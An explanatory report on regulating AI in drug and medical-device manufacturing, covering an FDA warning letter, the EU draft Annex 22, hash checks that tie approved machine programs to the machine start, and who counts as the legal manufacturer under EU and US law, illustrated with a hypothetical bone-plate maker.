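Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it starts again and uses AI for work under the manufacturing rules, the FDA requires an authorised person from the company's quality unit to check and approve everything an AI agent produces or suggests. Approval by a production supervisor would not be enough.

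A warning letter is a notice to one company and does not create a rule for others. Hubmayr argues that the FDA applied its existing standard, which is mostly right because 21 CFR 211.22 already required the quality unit to approve procedures and specifications. But the letter's phrase "any output or recommendations" is broader. A company whose AI agents produce hundreds of suggestions a day would struggle to review each one carefully, and the reviewer would soon approve them by habit. Limiting what the agents produce may work better than hiring more reviewers.

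Even after Purolea stopped production, its unexpired drugs were still on the US market. The FDA asked how the company would verify that they met their specifications, a check its quality unit should have made before releasing them.

### Europe's draft Annex 22

European regulators have proposed stricter rules for some uses of AI in making medicines. The six-page draft, *Annex 22*, would become part of the EU guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines. PIC/S, a cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates, worked on it with inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The draft would not apply to M's bone plate, but it is the clearest official attempt so far to decide which production decisions should not involve a language model.

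The draft covers critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A model in such a use should be static, so that it doesn't learn during operation, and deterministic, so that it always gives the same output for the same input. A camera system that sorts cracked tablets from whole ones could qualify. Companies should not use generative AI, including large language models, in critical applications, but they could use it for other work if qualified staff made sure the output was suitable.

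It isn't always clear whether a task is critical. If a language model drafts a production procedure and the quality unit reviews every line, the company could argue that its reviewers determine the quality of the medicine, while an inspector could argue that any error they miss directly affects the product. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) complained in its response that the draft doesn't define "direct impact". It also argued that risk comes in degrees, so a division into critical and non-critical is too crude.

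#### Why language models fit the draft badly

The argument for the exclusion is that testing an AI system today may not show how it will behave later. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, is sceptical of the exclusion but explains this difficulty well. A company's test result stays useful only while the system stays much the same, and several of the draft's controls stop working when the system is a language model from an outside vendor.

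The draft requires test cases that the model did not see in training. A company cannot show that its test cases are new to a model trained on much of the internet, so a good score may partly reflect memorization. The draft also calls for identifying which features of the input led to a decision. A language model can produce a plausible explanation, but that explanation is also model output and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

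Low confidence is supposed to send a case to a person, but a language model can give a false statement a high probability, because that probability measures how likely the words are to follow one another. The draft puts the tested model under change control, but a vendor may alter a hosted model without the company noticing.

Random variation in the answers is probably the least serious of these problems. A developer can make a language model's answers much more repeatable by turning off random sampling, but the model would then repeat its mistakes too.

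#### People are variable too

Drapeau's main objection is that medicine production already depends on people, who may reach different conclusions from the same facts on different days. Companies manage this by training and testing them, monitoring their work and giving a named person the final decision, rather than by requiring them to be deterministic. Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* makes a similar comparison with visual inspection, where validation teams have long dealt with variable results.

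ISPE wants companies to be allowed to use generative AI in critical work if they evaluate it rigorously and justify its use based on risk. The draft's own "no decrease" rule gives this position some support, because it requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Suppose human inspectors catch 80% of a certain defect, a simple frozen model catches 81%, and a language model catches 95%. The simple model could pass the rule, but the draft would exclude the language model regardless of its score.

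The comparison with people is imperfect because different inspectors tend to make different mistakes, so one may catch what another missed. If a company uses one model at twenty sites, the same mistake can occur at all of them on the same day. A manager can also ask an inspector what they saw, and an inspector's judgment doesn't usually change overnight, as a model's can after an update.

Consistency can even hide an error. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a company that used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations (departures from the normal process). The tool had been trained at a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, it did not find the words it had been trained to recognize and rated every deviation low or medium, although some should have been high. Quality staff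 approved each rating because it looked reasonable. Reviewers found the error only when they compared several months of ratings by site.

This case shows that human approval of single outputs can fail completely, which supports caution about using language models even with a person in the loop. But the fault came from using a model outside the conditions it had learned from, which can also happen with a deterministic model. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site, a remedy that would suit either kind of model.

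#### Testing the reviewer

The draft lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it treats that person, the operator, as part of the process. The company should write down the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's training and consistency, and keep records of the reviews. For important decisions with a lightly tested model, the operator may have to review every output. ISPE objected that this could discourage the use of machine learning, and suggested software that flags only unusual results for experts. That would save time, but it wouldn't have helped at the packaging site, where the ratings looked normal.

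Drapeau would test the person and the AI tool together, as makers of sterile medicines already test workers and equipment in a media fill. Workers run the normal filling process with a nutrient liquid in place of the drug, and any microbes that get in will grow. The result depends on both the equipment and the workers' technique, so neither can pass alone.

A company could similarly give a reviewer AI-written documents containing a made-up reference or an altered fact, under normal time pressure, and count how many of these errors the reviewer finds. Passing would qualify that person for one version of one tool on one task. Drapeau would reassess the reviewer if the version, tool or task changed. This is more work than a general AI training course, but it shows whether the reviewer can catch errors, and M could use the same method for the engineer who reviews V's drafts.

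#### Where the draft stands

The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. At a meeting with regulators in February 2026, industry representatives asked for generative AI to be allowed in critical uses under a robust risk-based framework (EMA, 2026). In May, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, told an interviewer that the drafters would consider basing the rule on a model's impact instead of its type (Cuddy and O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*).

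EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked experts how well guardrails can limit invented data and wrong advice, and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits to AI whatever the safeguards. It expected a report to follow. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists an industry association representative as the lead for each of the six topics on the open day. Regulators therefore heard many of the arguments from people who wanted the rule relaxed, although the drafting group met in private on the second day.

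The workshop did not change the published text, and Bhandari still described Annex 22 as a consultation draft on 4 November 2026. GMP Publishing's *EMA* reports that the inspectors' work plan set a target of the fourth quarter of 2026, while EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of a regulators' data group, give early 2027 for publication. Both dates could be right, since Drapeau explains that the work plan's date is for sending a final text to the European Commission.

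Drapeau expects the exclusion to soften, but admits that this is a reading of how regulators behave. It seems a fair guess, because an agency that didn't intend to change its position would have had little reason to ask about guardrails. A softer annex would let companies use language models for more of the work behind a release, but the Qualified Person would still have to certify the batch, because that role comes from legislation that an annex to the guidelines can't override.

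### Software that blocks release until someone has reviewed

A company can build the review into its software so that nobody can forget a step and still issue the document. *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (D'Souza, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that writes assembly instructions and disables PDF export until a reviewer has resolved the required flags.

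The prototype first stores the parts, their quantities and the order in which they fit together. Ordinary software works out the sequence of steps. A language model then writes one sentence per step and may use only the facts stored for that step. Simple rules and a second model call flag possible problems, such as a bolt with no tightening torque. The reviewer can edit the text, reorder the steps, and resolve or add flags.

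The team's single test run used a built-in assembly of a motor, a bracket and four bolts. The instructions kept the right order and gave the correct torque of 2.5 newton-metres. The software also put an electrical warning on the motor bracket, a piece of metal, because its name contains "motor". This mistake is harmless, but a reviewer who sees many like it may start clearing flags without reading them.

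The lock guarantees that someone has dealt with the flags, but not that they thought about them. An error that raises no flag doesn't hold up the export. M could improve on this by making the reviewer enter something they have to look up, such as the torque from the original drawing. If the reviewer reorders the steps, their order replaces the computed one, so the software should repeat its check on the new order before the export.

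M also needs to decide who can unlock the file for export. If the engineer who requested the draft can clear every flag and export the file, the software requires a review but not an independent one.

### Tying the release to the machine start

S may run a different machine program from the one M's engineer approved, perhaps because somebody corrected a speed at the machine or because an older version had the same file name. M's quality manager then releases plates made with a program that nobody approved, a mismatch that good records would reveal.

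| Moment | What M or S should record | What an investigator can find out later |
|---|---|---|
| V's tool drafts the program | The tool's version, the engineer's request and the unedited output | Whether the tool made the error, and which other parts came from the same version |
| The engineer approves it | The engineer's name, the checks, the edits, the final file and its fingerprint | Who accepted the program, and on what evidence |
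| S starts the machine | The operator, the time, the tool lengths and the fingerprint of the loaded file | Whether the approved program was the one in the machine |
| M releases the plates | The quality manager's name, the measurements and a link to the earlier records | Which plates a faulty program affects |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from the whole contents of a file. One common method, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. If someone changes a depth in the program from Z-2.0 to Z-20.0, the hash changes completely, even though the two files look almost identical.

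The prototype by D'Souza and colleagues also uses SHA-256, but only to recognise a repeated request and reuse the stored answer, not to show which document a reviewer released. To show which machine program was released, M has to calculate the program's fingerprint after the engineer's last edit and include it in the signed approval. S's software then calculates the fingerprint of the file in the machine just before the start, and blocks the start if the two fingerprints differ.

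The comparison detects changes only in what the fingerprint covers. A machine program can call a smaller program already stored in the control, for example to drill a pattern of holes. If M's fingerprint covers only the main file, someone can change the smaller one and the codes will still match. The tool lengths and the position of the block are also usually stored outside the program, so a matching fingerprint wouldn't reveal the 20 mm error in cutter length from the earlier example. S should therefore record those values alongside the code.

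Some mismatches will be harmless. Transfer software may change the line endings or add a header, which changes the fingerprint even though every movement is the same. M and S should agree on the exact form of the file before the first batch, or operators will get used to overriding the warning. If an operator needs to change the program for a good reason, S can send the new version back to M for approval, with a new fingerprint.

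Someone who can alter both the program and the stored fingerprint can make them match. M can prevent this by keeping the approved fingerprint in a system that S's staff can read but not change. The control must also run the same file that the software checked, not a second copy. Proving that the approved program ran requires a log from the machine itself, which some older controls cannot provide. In that case, S can lock editing at the panel and load programs from a protected server. This is weaker evidence than a log but much better than a file name.

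European regulators are moving in the same direction for medicines. Draft Annex 22 calls for measures to detect unauthorised changes to a tested model. Two revisions put out for consultation with it would tighten the rules on electronic records, signatures and audit trails (automatic logs of who changed what and when), according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*.

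M's contract with S has to cover all this, because M can't inspect records that S never agreed to keep. Hubmayr considers a quality agreement incomplete if it doesn't mention AI, and suggests asking contractors where they use it, how they record human review and which changes require a new validation. M should also ask who may edit a program at the machine. For a batch with one attended start and 40 automatic ones, S's log should contain 41 fingerprints that all match the approved one. Software can compare them quickly, so M's quality manager can concentrate on batches where one differs.

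## Who is the legal manufacturer?

If S's mill cuts a plate too thin and it snaps, the regulator will start with M, because the plate carries M's name. In European product law, the manufacturer is normally the company that sells a product under its own name, even if it owns no machines and bought the design from somebody else. The law uses the term "manufacturer", but people in the medical-device trade add "legal" to distinguish this company from the factory.

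### The European definitions

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, defines a manufacturer in Article 2(30) as whoever makes a device, or has somebody else design or make it, and markets it under their own name or trade mark. M meets both conditions. S makes the plates but doesn't market them, and V has only sold M software.

The regulation counts any commercial supply as marketing, whether paid or free, so M is also the manufacturer of the sample plates it gives to a hospital.

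Article 3(18) of the European Union's Machinery Regulation contains nearly the same test, but it also treats a company as a manufacturer if it makes machinery and puts it into service for its own use, even if it doesn't sell the machinery.

Suppose S buys a robot arm and a gripper and builds a loader that feeds titanium blocks into its mill. If the arm can't do a particular job by itself, it counts as partly completed machinery, and its supplier's paperwork covers only the arm. Once S connects the arm, gripper and mill so that they work as a whole, the combined cell is itself machinery, and S is probably its manufacturer. S then has to assess the risks of the whole cell, such as a person standing between the arm and the open door. It also has to write the technical documentation, declare that the cell meets the requirements, and attach the CE marking, the letters a manufacturer uses to show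 that a product complies with European product law.

This rule can make a shop the legal manufacturer even if it has never thought of itself as a machine builder. An AI tool that writes control programs makes such projects easier, so more shops may take on this role without noticing. S could avoid it by ordering a complete cell from a company that sells cells under its own name.

### The American definition

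In US device law, a company's duties depend on what it does. The FDA's 2021 discussion paper, *3D Printing Medical Devices at the Point of Care*, quotes the definition of a manufacturer that applied at the time, which covered anyone who designs, manufactures, fabricates, assembles or processes a finished device. It also covered contract sterilisation, relabelling, repacking and specification development, which means deciding what a device must be like and having other companies make it.

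Several companies can therefore be manufacturers of the same plate. M qualifies because it designed the plate, and S probably qualifies because it milled it. A firm with three employees would also qualify if it specified the plate's dimensions, material and strength and ordered everything else from other companies.

V is less likely to be the legal manufacturer. The FDA doesn't generally require companies that make general-purpose equipment, such as mills, lathes and 3D printers, to list it with the agency or obtain marketing authorisation. The same reasoning probably applies to general-purpose design software. But if V's own engineers ran the tool and sent M a finished specification, V would look much more like a specification developer, even if a licence agreement made M responsible for all output.

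### Why the role follows the name

The European approach can seem hard on M, which may have neither drawn nor milled the plate. The best argument for it is that the company that markets a product also decides what it is for. Under the Medical Device Regulation, an object is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. S receives a drawing of a titanium strip with holes. S can't tell from the drawing whether the strip will hold a child's forearm or an adult's shin, so it can't judge whether the strip is strong enough. M chose the use, and the right strength, instructions and warnings all depend on that choice.

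The rule also keeps one firm responsible for the whole product when the work is split between suppliers. Suppose M buys the design from one firm, the machine program from V, the milling from S and the cleaning from a fourth company. The designer adds a narrow groove, and the standard cleaning process leaves oil in it. Every supplier has done what its contract required, but the plate harms a patient. Only M had the job of checking how the suppliers' work combined. If each firm answered only for its own task, M could escape most of its duties by outsourcing everything.

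Naming one company on the product is also practical. A surgeon holding a broken plate can read the name on it but can't tell who wrote the machine program. The regulator needs one company that holds the whole file and can stop sales, even though a court may later hold a wider group of companies liable for damages.

The company named as the manufacturer can be the one that knows least about the device. A brand owner that buys complete plates may never see the supplier's drawings, because the supplier keeps them as trade secrets. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the Medical Device Regulation that addresses this problem. Under the proposal, the firm that designed and made a device would keep the relevant parts of the technical file and show them to the authorities on request. The brand owner would have to ensure that the firm did so, and would keep the remaining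 parts, including the label, the instructions and the documents on monitoring after sale.

This would let suppliers protect their drawings without hiding them from regulators. However, a brand owner that has never seen the strength calculations will struggle to judge a complaint about a broken plate.

### What M takes on with its name

The duties in the table come from Article 10 of the Medical Device Regulation, in the 2017 text on EUR-Lex. The last column is practical advice for M.

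| Duty | What it means for the bone plate | What M needs from S or V |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risk | Identify how the plate could harm a patient and reduce those risks | S's common milling defects and V's known design errors |
| Evaluate clinical evidence | Collect and assess data on how such plates perform in patients | Usually nothing |
| Keep a technical file | Document the design, production and tests well enough for an authority to assess them | S's process records and the version of V's tool |
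| Declare conformity | State that the plate meets the requirements, and attach the CE marking | Evidence, but not a signature |
| Control suppliers | Choose and check the companies that do the work | Access to S's records and notice of changes to V's tool |
| Monitor the plate after sale | Collect complaints and look for patterns | S's batch records |
| Correct, withdraw or recall | Act immediately if the plates do not comply | Help in tracing the affected plates |

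The declaration of conformity shows most clearly who the legal manufacturer is. Under Article 19, M assumes responsibility for the plate's compliance by drawing up the declaration. For an implant such as this one, M also needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses manufacturers' work under the regulation. Neither the certificate nor a promise from S that the plates are fine relieves M of that responsibility.

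M must keep the file for at least 15 years after it places the last plate on the market, so if it sells its last plate in 2036, it must keep the file until at least 2051. By then V may have closed or replaced its model many times, so a reader must be able to understand the plate from the file without V's tool. For example, the file should include a note on why the plate is 3 mm thick, because a link to a conversation with an AI tool probably won't work in 2051.

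#### A recall

Suppose a hospital reports that two plates have snapped and both patients needed another operation. These are probably serious incidents under the regulation, because they caused a serious deterioration in the patients' health. M has to report them and find out which other plates might fail. S's records show that both plates came from a batch of 200, which S milled after somebody changed a cutting depth.

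M withdraws the plates that distributors still have and recalls those on hospital shelves. It can't simply recall the ones inside patients, since removing a plate may be more dangerous than leaving it in. M instead sends surgeons a field safety notice, which explains the problem and what to do about it, and the surgeons decide with each patient whether to remove the plate.

M has to do all of this even if S alone made the mistake. Its contract with S may let it recover the cost later, but M can't wait for that dispute to be settled before warning the surgeons.

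Article 10 also requires M to have enough financial cover for its potential liability, in proportion to the risk, the type of device and the size of the company. The European Commission's proposal would delete the paragraph that contains this duty, as well as the rule under which an authority helps an injured patient obtain the manufacturer's documents.

### Five ways to supply the same plate

In the table, the plate and the titanium stay the same, and F is another company that already sells bone plates. The last column applies the definition in the FDA's 2021 paper.

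| Arrangement | Manufacturer in the EU | Likely to have manufacturer duties in the US |
|---|---|---|
| M designs the plate, S mills it, and M sells it | M | M and S, each for its own work |
| S sells M's design under S's name | S | S, and M as the designer |
| M sells F's plate under M's name | M, unless the label names F as manufacturer under an agreement | F, and M if it relabels the plate |
| A hospital prints plates for its own patients | The hospital, with fewer duties if it qualifies for an exemption | The hospital, unless another company's printing system covers the plates |
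| V has plates made and sells them under V's name | V | V, and the company that mills them |

#### M designs and S mills

This is ordinary contract manufacturing. S can mill every plate M sells and still not be the manufacturer under European law. But when M registers the plate, it must identify S, because Article 10(15) requires it to name any other person or company that designs or makes the device. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) corrected a cross-reference in this rule so that it points to the registration of devices.

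Whether M also has to register V depends on who designed the plate. If M's engineer set the loads, ran V's tool and chose among its proposals, the natural reading is that M designed the plate with V's software. If M sent V a short description and received a finished design, V was probably an outside designer, however much of the work its software did. Many projects will fall between these cases, so M would be sensible to record who made the main decisions.

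#### S sells under its own name

If S licenses the design from M and engraves its own name on the plates, S becomes the manufacturer, although its operators do the same work as before. It then needs a risk management system, a clinical evaluation, a technical file and a person responsible for regulatory compliance, as well as its milling records.

S can't reconstruct most of this from the drawing. It needs to know, for example, why M tested the plate at 600 newtons and which patients that figure was supposed to represent. If S licenses only the CAD model and the machine program, it can make the plate but can't lawfully sell it. S should therefore obtain the design file and the right to keep using it before it orders the engraving.

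#### M rebrands another firm's plate

Under Article 16, a company that supplies a device under its own name takes on the manufacturer's duties. M would then be responsible for F's design, even if M never influenced it. Distributors and importers have an exception. If M only distributes the plate, M and F can agree that the label will name F as the manufacturer and that F will meet the manufacturer's requirements. M's brand can then appear on the box while F remains the manufacturer.

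M can also become the legal manufacturer without changing the name. If F intended its plate for forearms and M sells it for shins, M has changed the intended purpose. If M drills an extra hole, it has modified the plate in a way that may affect compliance. Translating F's instructions doesn't count as a modification, and neither does changing the outer packaging where a national market requires it, as long as this can't affect the plate. If M opens the packaging that keeps a plate sterile, the regulation presumes that the plate has been harmed.

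Under Article 16, a person who adapts a device already on the market for an individual patient, without changing its intended purpose, doesn't take on the manufacturer's duties. A surgeon can therefore bend F's plate to fit a patient's bone without having to write a technical file.

#### V sells finished plates

If V uses its own tool to design plates, orders them from S and sells them as V plates, V is the manufacturer. It has the same duties as a company whose engineers draw everything by hand. This is true even though V started as a software company and the European Union's AI Act may separately treat it as the provider of its AI tool.

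The answer is less clear if V sells a design file and the customer makes the titanium plate. V's name is on the file, but the plate may carry no name. Software can be a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation, but a design file that only describes a shape isn't obviously software with a medical purpose. A customer that makes the plate and markets it under its own name is easier to identify as the manufacturer than V is, but a hospital that makes the plate may not market it at all.

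### Hospitals that print implants

Suppose a hospital has to treat a child whose forearm curves so unusually that no standard plate fits, even after bending. A hospital engineer uses V's tool to turn a scan of the arm into a design, then prints the plate in titanium on site. The hospital has designed and made an implant, but it hasn't sold it or put it on the open market.

#### The European in-house exemption

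The Medical Device Regulation applies to a device that a hospital makes and uses itself, because such a device counts as having been put into service. Article 5(5) exempts the hospital from most of the regulation, including the requirements for CE marking and a notified body, but the device must still meet the relevant general safety and performance requirements.

To qualify for the exemption, the hospital must work under an appropriate quality management system and document the plate's design, production process and performance. It must publish a declaration with its name and address, review what happens to its patients, and correct any problems. It may not transfer the plate to another legal entity, so a hospital group that puts its printers in a separate company could lose the exemption.

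The hospital also has to justify why an equivalent device on the market can't meet the needs of its target patient group at all, or well enough. The child's plate may pass this test, but a copy of M's standard plate would almost certainly fail, even if the hospital could print it for a tenth of the price.

The exemption excludes production on an industrial scale, but Article 5 sets no numerical threshold. Production looks industrial if a hospital makes 4,000 identical plates a year, but not if it makes 40 different ones for 40 unusual bones. Citeline's *EU Guidance Details When In-House Devices Are Exempt From MDR and IVDR* reports that the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings national regulators together, has endorsed 20 pages of guidance on the exemption.

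The words "used only within health institutions" cause another problem. BioMed Alliance (2026), a European group of biomedical societies, points out that a literal reading prevents a hospital from giving a patient an orthotic to use at home. The same reading could exclude bone plates, which are needed mostly after the patient leaves. A more sensible reading is that the hospital uses a plate when its surgeon implants it. That would cover the child's plate but not the orthotic, so BioMed Alliance wants the text changed.

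#### Is the exemption safe enough?

The argument for the exemption is that some patients need devices that no company will make for them. A hospital also sees its patients again and can talk to the surgeon about each result, which M usually can't do.

The main drawback is that defects are harder to detect in small numbers of plates. Suppose a hospital implants 20 printed plates a year and 5% fail. The chance that it sees no failures in a year is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If M sold 2,000 plates with the same failure rate, it would expect about 100 failures and would almost certainly notice the pattern. The hospital's plates also differ in shape, so even two failures may not show whether the design method or the printing was at fault.

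A hospital that builds an implant for its own patient can avoid most of a manufacturer's duties, whereas the Machinery Regulation imposes nearly all of them on S if it builds a loader for its own factory. This difference is easier to defend if hospitals use the exemption only for needs that the market doesn't meet, so that condition deserves strict enforcement.

AI tools make this question more important because they can let a hospital with one engineer design far more implants without giving it M's testing laboratory or complaint records. The engineer should therefore have a way to check an implant's strength that doesn't depend on V's tool, such as bending a spare plate from the same print run until it breaks.

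#### Custom-made devices

The hospital could instead order the child's plate from M. The Medical Device Regulation has a separate procedure for custom-made devices, which a company makes for a particular patient to the written prescription of an authorised professional, such as a surgeon. The surgeon sets out the specific design characteristics in the prescription and is responsible for them. M is still the manufacturer if it supplies the plate under its name.

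M has less paperwork because the plate carries no CE marking and needs no ordinary declaration of conformity. M keeps documentation on the plate and supplies a statement that identifies the patient by name, acronym or code. M still has to manage risk and run a quality management system.

This procedure doesn't cover every device made to fit one person. Suppose M offers a plate whose curve its software adjusts to each patient's scan, within limits that M has tested. That plate is closer to a standard product with adjustable dimensions than to a surgeon's own design, so M would probably have to follow the ordinary procedure. Similarly, the FDA's 2021 paper calls a device "patient-matched" if it was created using the patient's own medical images, but such a device isn't automatically a custom device under US law.

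#### The FDA's three scenarios

The FDA's paper discusses three ways for an American hospital to print devices, and the division of duties depends on how much of the work the hospital does itself.

In one arrangement, the hospital buys a medical device production system, a package of software, materials, printer and instructions for making a particular type of device. The company that sells the system is responsible for it and for the devices it produces. As long as the hospital follows the labelling, it is generally just a user, as it would be with a scanner. One of the paper's examples is a system for printing polymer plates that cover holes in the skull. The hospital already owns the right printer, so it adds the validated software, the specified material and the settings.

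If V sold its design tool as part of a package for printing bone plates, the FDA would regard the package as a medical device and V as its manufacturer. This is the clearest way for V to become responsible for plates that somebody else prints. The European regulation has no named category for such packages.

Alternatively, a device company can set up its own printers in or near the hospital. It might lease a room there and work under its existing quality system. The company remains responsible, and the hospital is its customer. Surgeons nearby will keep asking for small changes, though, and some changes to an authorised device may require a new submission to the agency.

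In the remaining scenario, the hospital does everything itself and takes on all the duties of a traditional manufacturer. The paper's examples include patient-matched titanium skull plates, which are very similar to the child's forearm plate. The hospital would have to register, run a quality system, and report injuries and recalls, and it might need marketing authorisation. A European hospital with the same printer could be exempt from most of the equivalent duties.

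The boundaries between these scenarios are uncertain because printing is rarely the last step. A printed plate may need heat treatment, drilling or sterilisation. If a hospital prints the plate on another company's system and then drills the holes, it may have started manufacturing. The agency asked whether hospitals should do such work, and whether it should relax the rules for very low-risk items, such as an adapter that helps a patient hold a comb.

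The paper states that it sets no policy. The FDA took comments until 7 February 2022 and said it expected to issue draft guidance afterwards. A hospital should therefore check the agency's current guidance before relying on any of the three scenarios.

#### What Europe may change

The European Commission's proposal of December 2025 would loosen the in-house exemption. A hospital could transfer a device to another hospital if patient health, patient safety or public health justified it. Both hospitals would have to keep the device traceable, and the receiving hospital would have to report any incident to the hospital that made it. If a company began selling an equivalent device, the hospital could continue making its own for up to ten years after learning of the equivalent.

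If M launched a plate for curved forearms in 2028 and the hospital heard about it that year, the hospital could keep printing until 2038. The long transition would protect a hospital that has invested in printers, but it would give M less reason to develop the plate. Transfers would also make the hospital more like an ordinary supplier, because it would be making implants for patients it never sees. The ban on industrial-scale production would remain, and so would the wording on use within health institutions, which BioMed Alliance objects to.

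None of this is law yet. In June 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reported that national governments broadly supported the proposal but wanted more work on it. Several were cautious about the combined effect of so many simplifications. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the European Parliament's public health committee has since adopted its position. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the proposal, with some changes.

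The full European Parliament aims to vote on the reform in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union. The UK Government expects the European Union to adopt it in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*. Until the reform takes effect, a hospital that sends a printed plate to a separate hospital can't use the exemption for that plate.

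### Why an AI tool cannot be the manufacturer

Both European definitions require a manufacturer to be a "natural or legal person". A natural person is a human being. A legal person is an organisation, such as a company or a public hospital, that can own property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name. V's AI tool is neither, so it would not qualify as the manufacturer even if it designed the plate, wrote the machine program, chose S and drafted the whole technical file.

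The restriction has practical reasons. A manufacturer has to sign a declaration, pay for a recall and still be available to an authority many years later. An AI tool has no money of its own to pay for replacement plates. Its owner would have to pay any fine, and switching the tool off would leave patients with nobody to contact.

A legislature could create a new kind of legal person for AI systems, as the law already does for companies, and require each system to hold money and insurance. But V could then put each risky product under a separate AI "manufacturer" with just enough money to satisfy the rules. Companies already use thinly funded subsidiaries this way, and AI manufacturers would probably make the problem worse. Patients would gain little unless V also remained responsible.

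A company run almost entirely by AI agents is a more realistic case. The company could be the manufacturer because it is a legal person, but it would still need a human to serve as the person responsible for regulatory compliance under Article 15. The European Commission wants to drop the detailed qualifications for this post but keep the post.

M can't pass the role to V by contract either. Under the Medical Device Regulation, if M were based outside the European Union, it would have to appoint an authorised representative there to keep documents and deal with regulators. Even then, M could not transfer its duties to design the plate properly, manage its risks or correct a dangerous batch. V can promise to pay M if the tool makes a mistake, and M should probably ask for that promise, but the regulator will still expect M to explain why the plate was thick enough.

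## What changes when a company builds an AI tool into its product?

A company that builds an AI tool into its product usually becomes responsible for the AI, even if another company trained the model. It needs information and promises from the vendor that an ordinary user would not need. In the European Union, its duties also depend on the kind of product, because a 2026 law treats AI in machinery differently from AI in medical devices.

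### One vendor's AI in three places

So far, M has used V's tool only in its own office, and has sold only titanium. Suppose M also sells a surgical drill for making screw holes in bone. A model from V detects when the bit is about to break through the far side of the bone and stops it before it reaches the nerves and blood vessels behind it. B, a company that builds milling machines, sells S a mill with another of V's models built in. That model monitors the cutter through a camera and stops it if a hand comes near.

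| Where the AI is | Provider of the AI | Integrator | Deployer | Legal manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In M's office, designing the plate | V | Nobody | M | M, of the plate |
| In the surgical drill | M | M | The hospital | M, of the drill |
| In S's mill | B, with few direct duties under the AI Act | B | S | B, of the mill |

V sells the design tool under its own name, so it is that tool's provider. For the drill and the mill, V only supplies a component. The AI Act has no separate "integrator" role, although *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) lists integrators alongside model providers, fine-tuners and deployers.

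The duties differ mainly because of when the AI acts. The design tool finishes its work before M approves the plate, so M can measure and test the result. The drill's AI makes new decisions in every operation, after M has released the drill. M can't check each of those decisions, so it has to show in advance that the AI will work in future patients. B likewise has to show in advance that its AI will respond correctly to the hands of S's operators.

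If the camera stops the cutter halfway through a pass and the stop leaves a mark on a plate, M has to catch the mark through its checks on S, like any other milling fault.

### When AI in a product is high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk AI systems. Under Article 6(1), AI is high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and if the law for that product requires an outside body to assess it. M's drill meets both conditions, because its AI is meant to prevent injuries and a powered surgical drill needs a certificate from a notified body. V's design tool isn't a safety component of the plate, because it never becomes part of it.

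The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The provider sets that purpose, so its own description of the AI partly determines whether the component qualifies. A component also qualifies if its failure would endanger someone, regardless of the provider's description.

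Suppose M adds AI that predicts when the drill's battery needs replacing. M could call this a convenience, which the Act exempts, but a wrong prediction could let the battery die while a surgeon is drilling. M has to work out how dangerous that is before it relies on the exemption. A spare battery on the tray may reduce the danger enough for the exemption to apply.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

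The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, on a European Commission website, covers deployers, distributors and other third parties that take on a provider's duties. Suppose V also sells software that marks possible fractures on X-rays. The software is a high-risk medical device, V is its provider and a hospital is its deployer.

The hospital becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the software. The companies may divide the duties differently by contract, though Article 25 mentions this option only for rebranding.

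The hospital also becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification and the software remains high-risk. Suppose V had the software assessed for adults, and the hospital retrains it on X-rays of children. Children's bones have growth plates, soft areas that look like dark lines on an X-ray and can resemble fractures. The retrained software is used on different patients and makes different mistakes, so V's assessment no longer covers it.

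Finally, a company becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of an AI system that was not high-risk and the new purpose makes the system high-risk. If M connects a general-purpose chatbot to patients' scans and sells it to surgeons for choosing screw lengths, M is the provider, even though it has not altered the model.

#### Where the boundary is unclear

Office use is harder to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) compares two ways of using a general-purpose system in recruitment, which the Act lists as a high-risk area. A company that builds a tool to filter and rank applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The company's position is less clear if staff rank the applicants themselves but ask a general assistant to summarise the CVs.

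Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. Companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in where the threshold is set, gave support or input to the series the paper belongs to, but the concern is reasonable. If S's office manager pastes one CV into a chatbot, requiring S to run a conformity assessment would be odd. A sensible test is whether S set the system up for the high-risk task, for example with a template that scores every applicant.

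As Schnurr points out, Article 25 is not well suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour, and an AI agent can be such a system. Suppose S gives an agent access to its schedule and personnel records to plan production. The agent might start assigning operators to jobs based on their past scrap rates, although nobody at S chose that purpose. S can avoid the question by not giving the agent access to the personnel records.

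### When a product manufacturer is the provider

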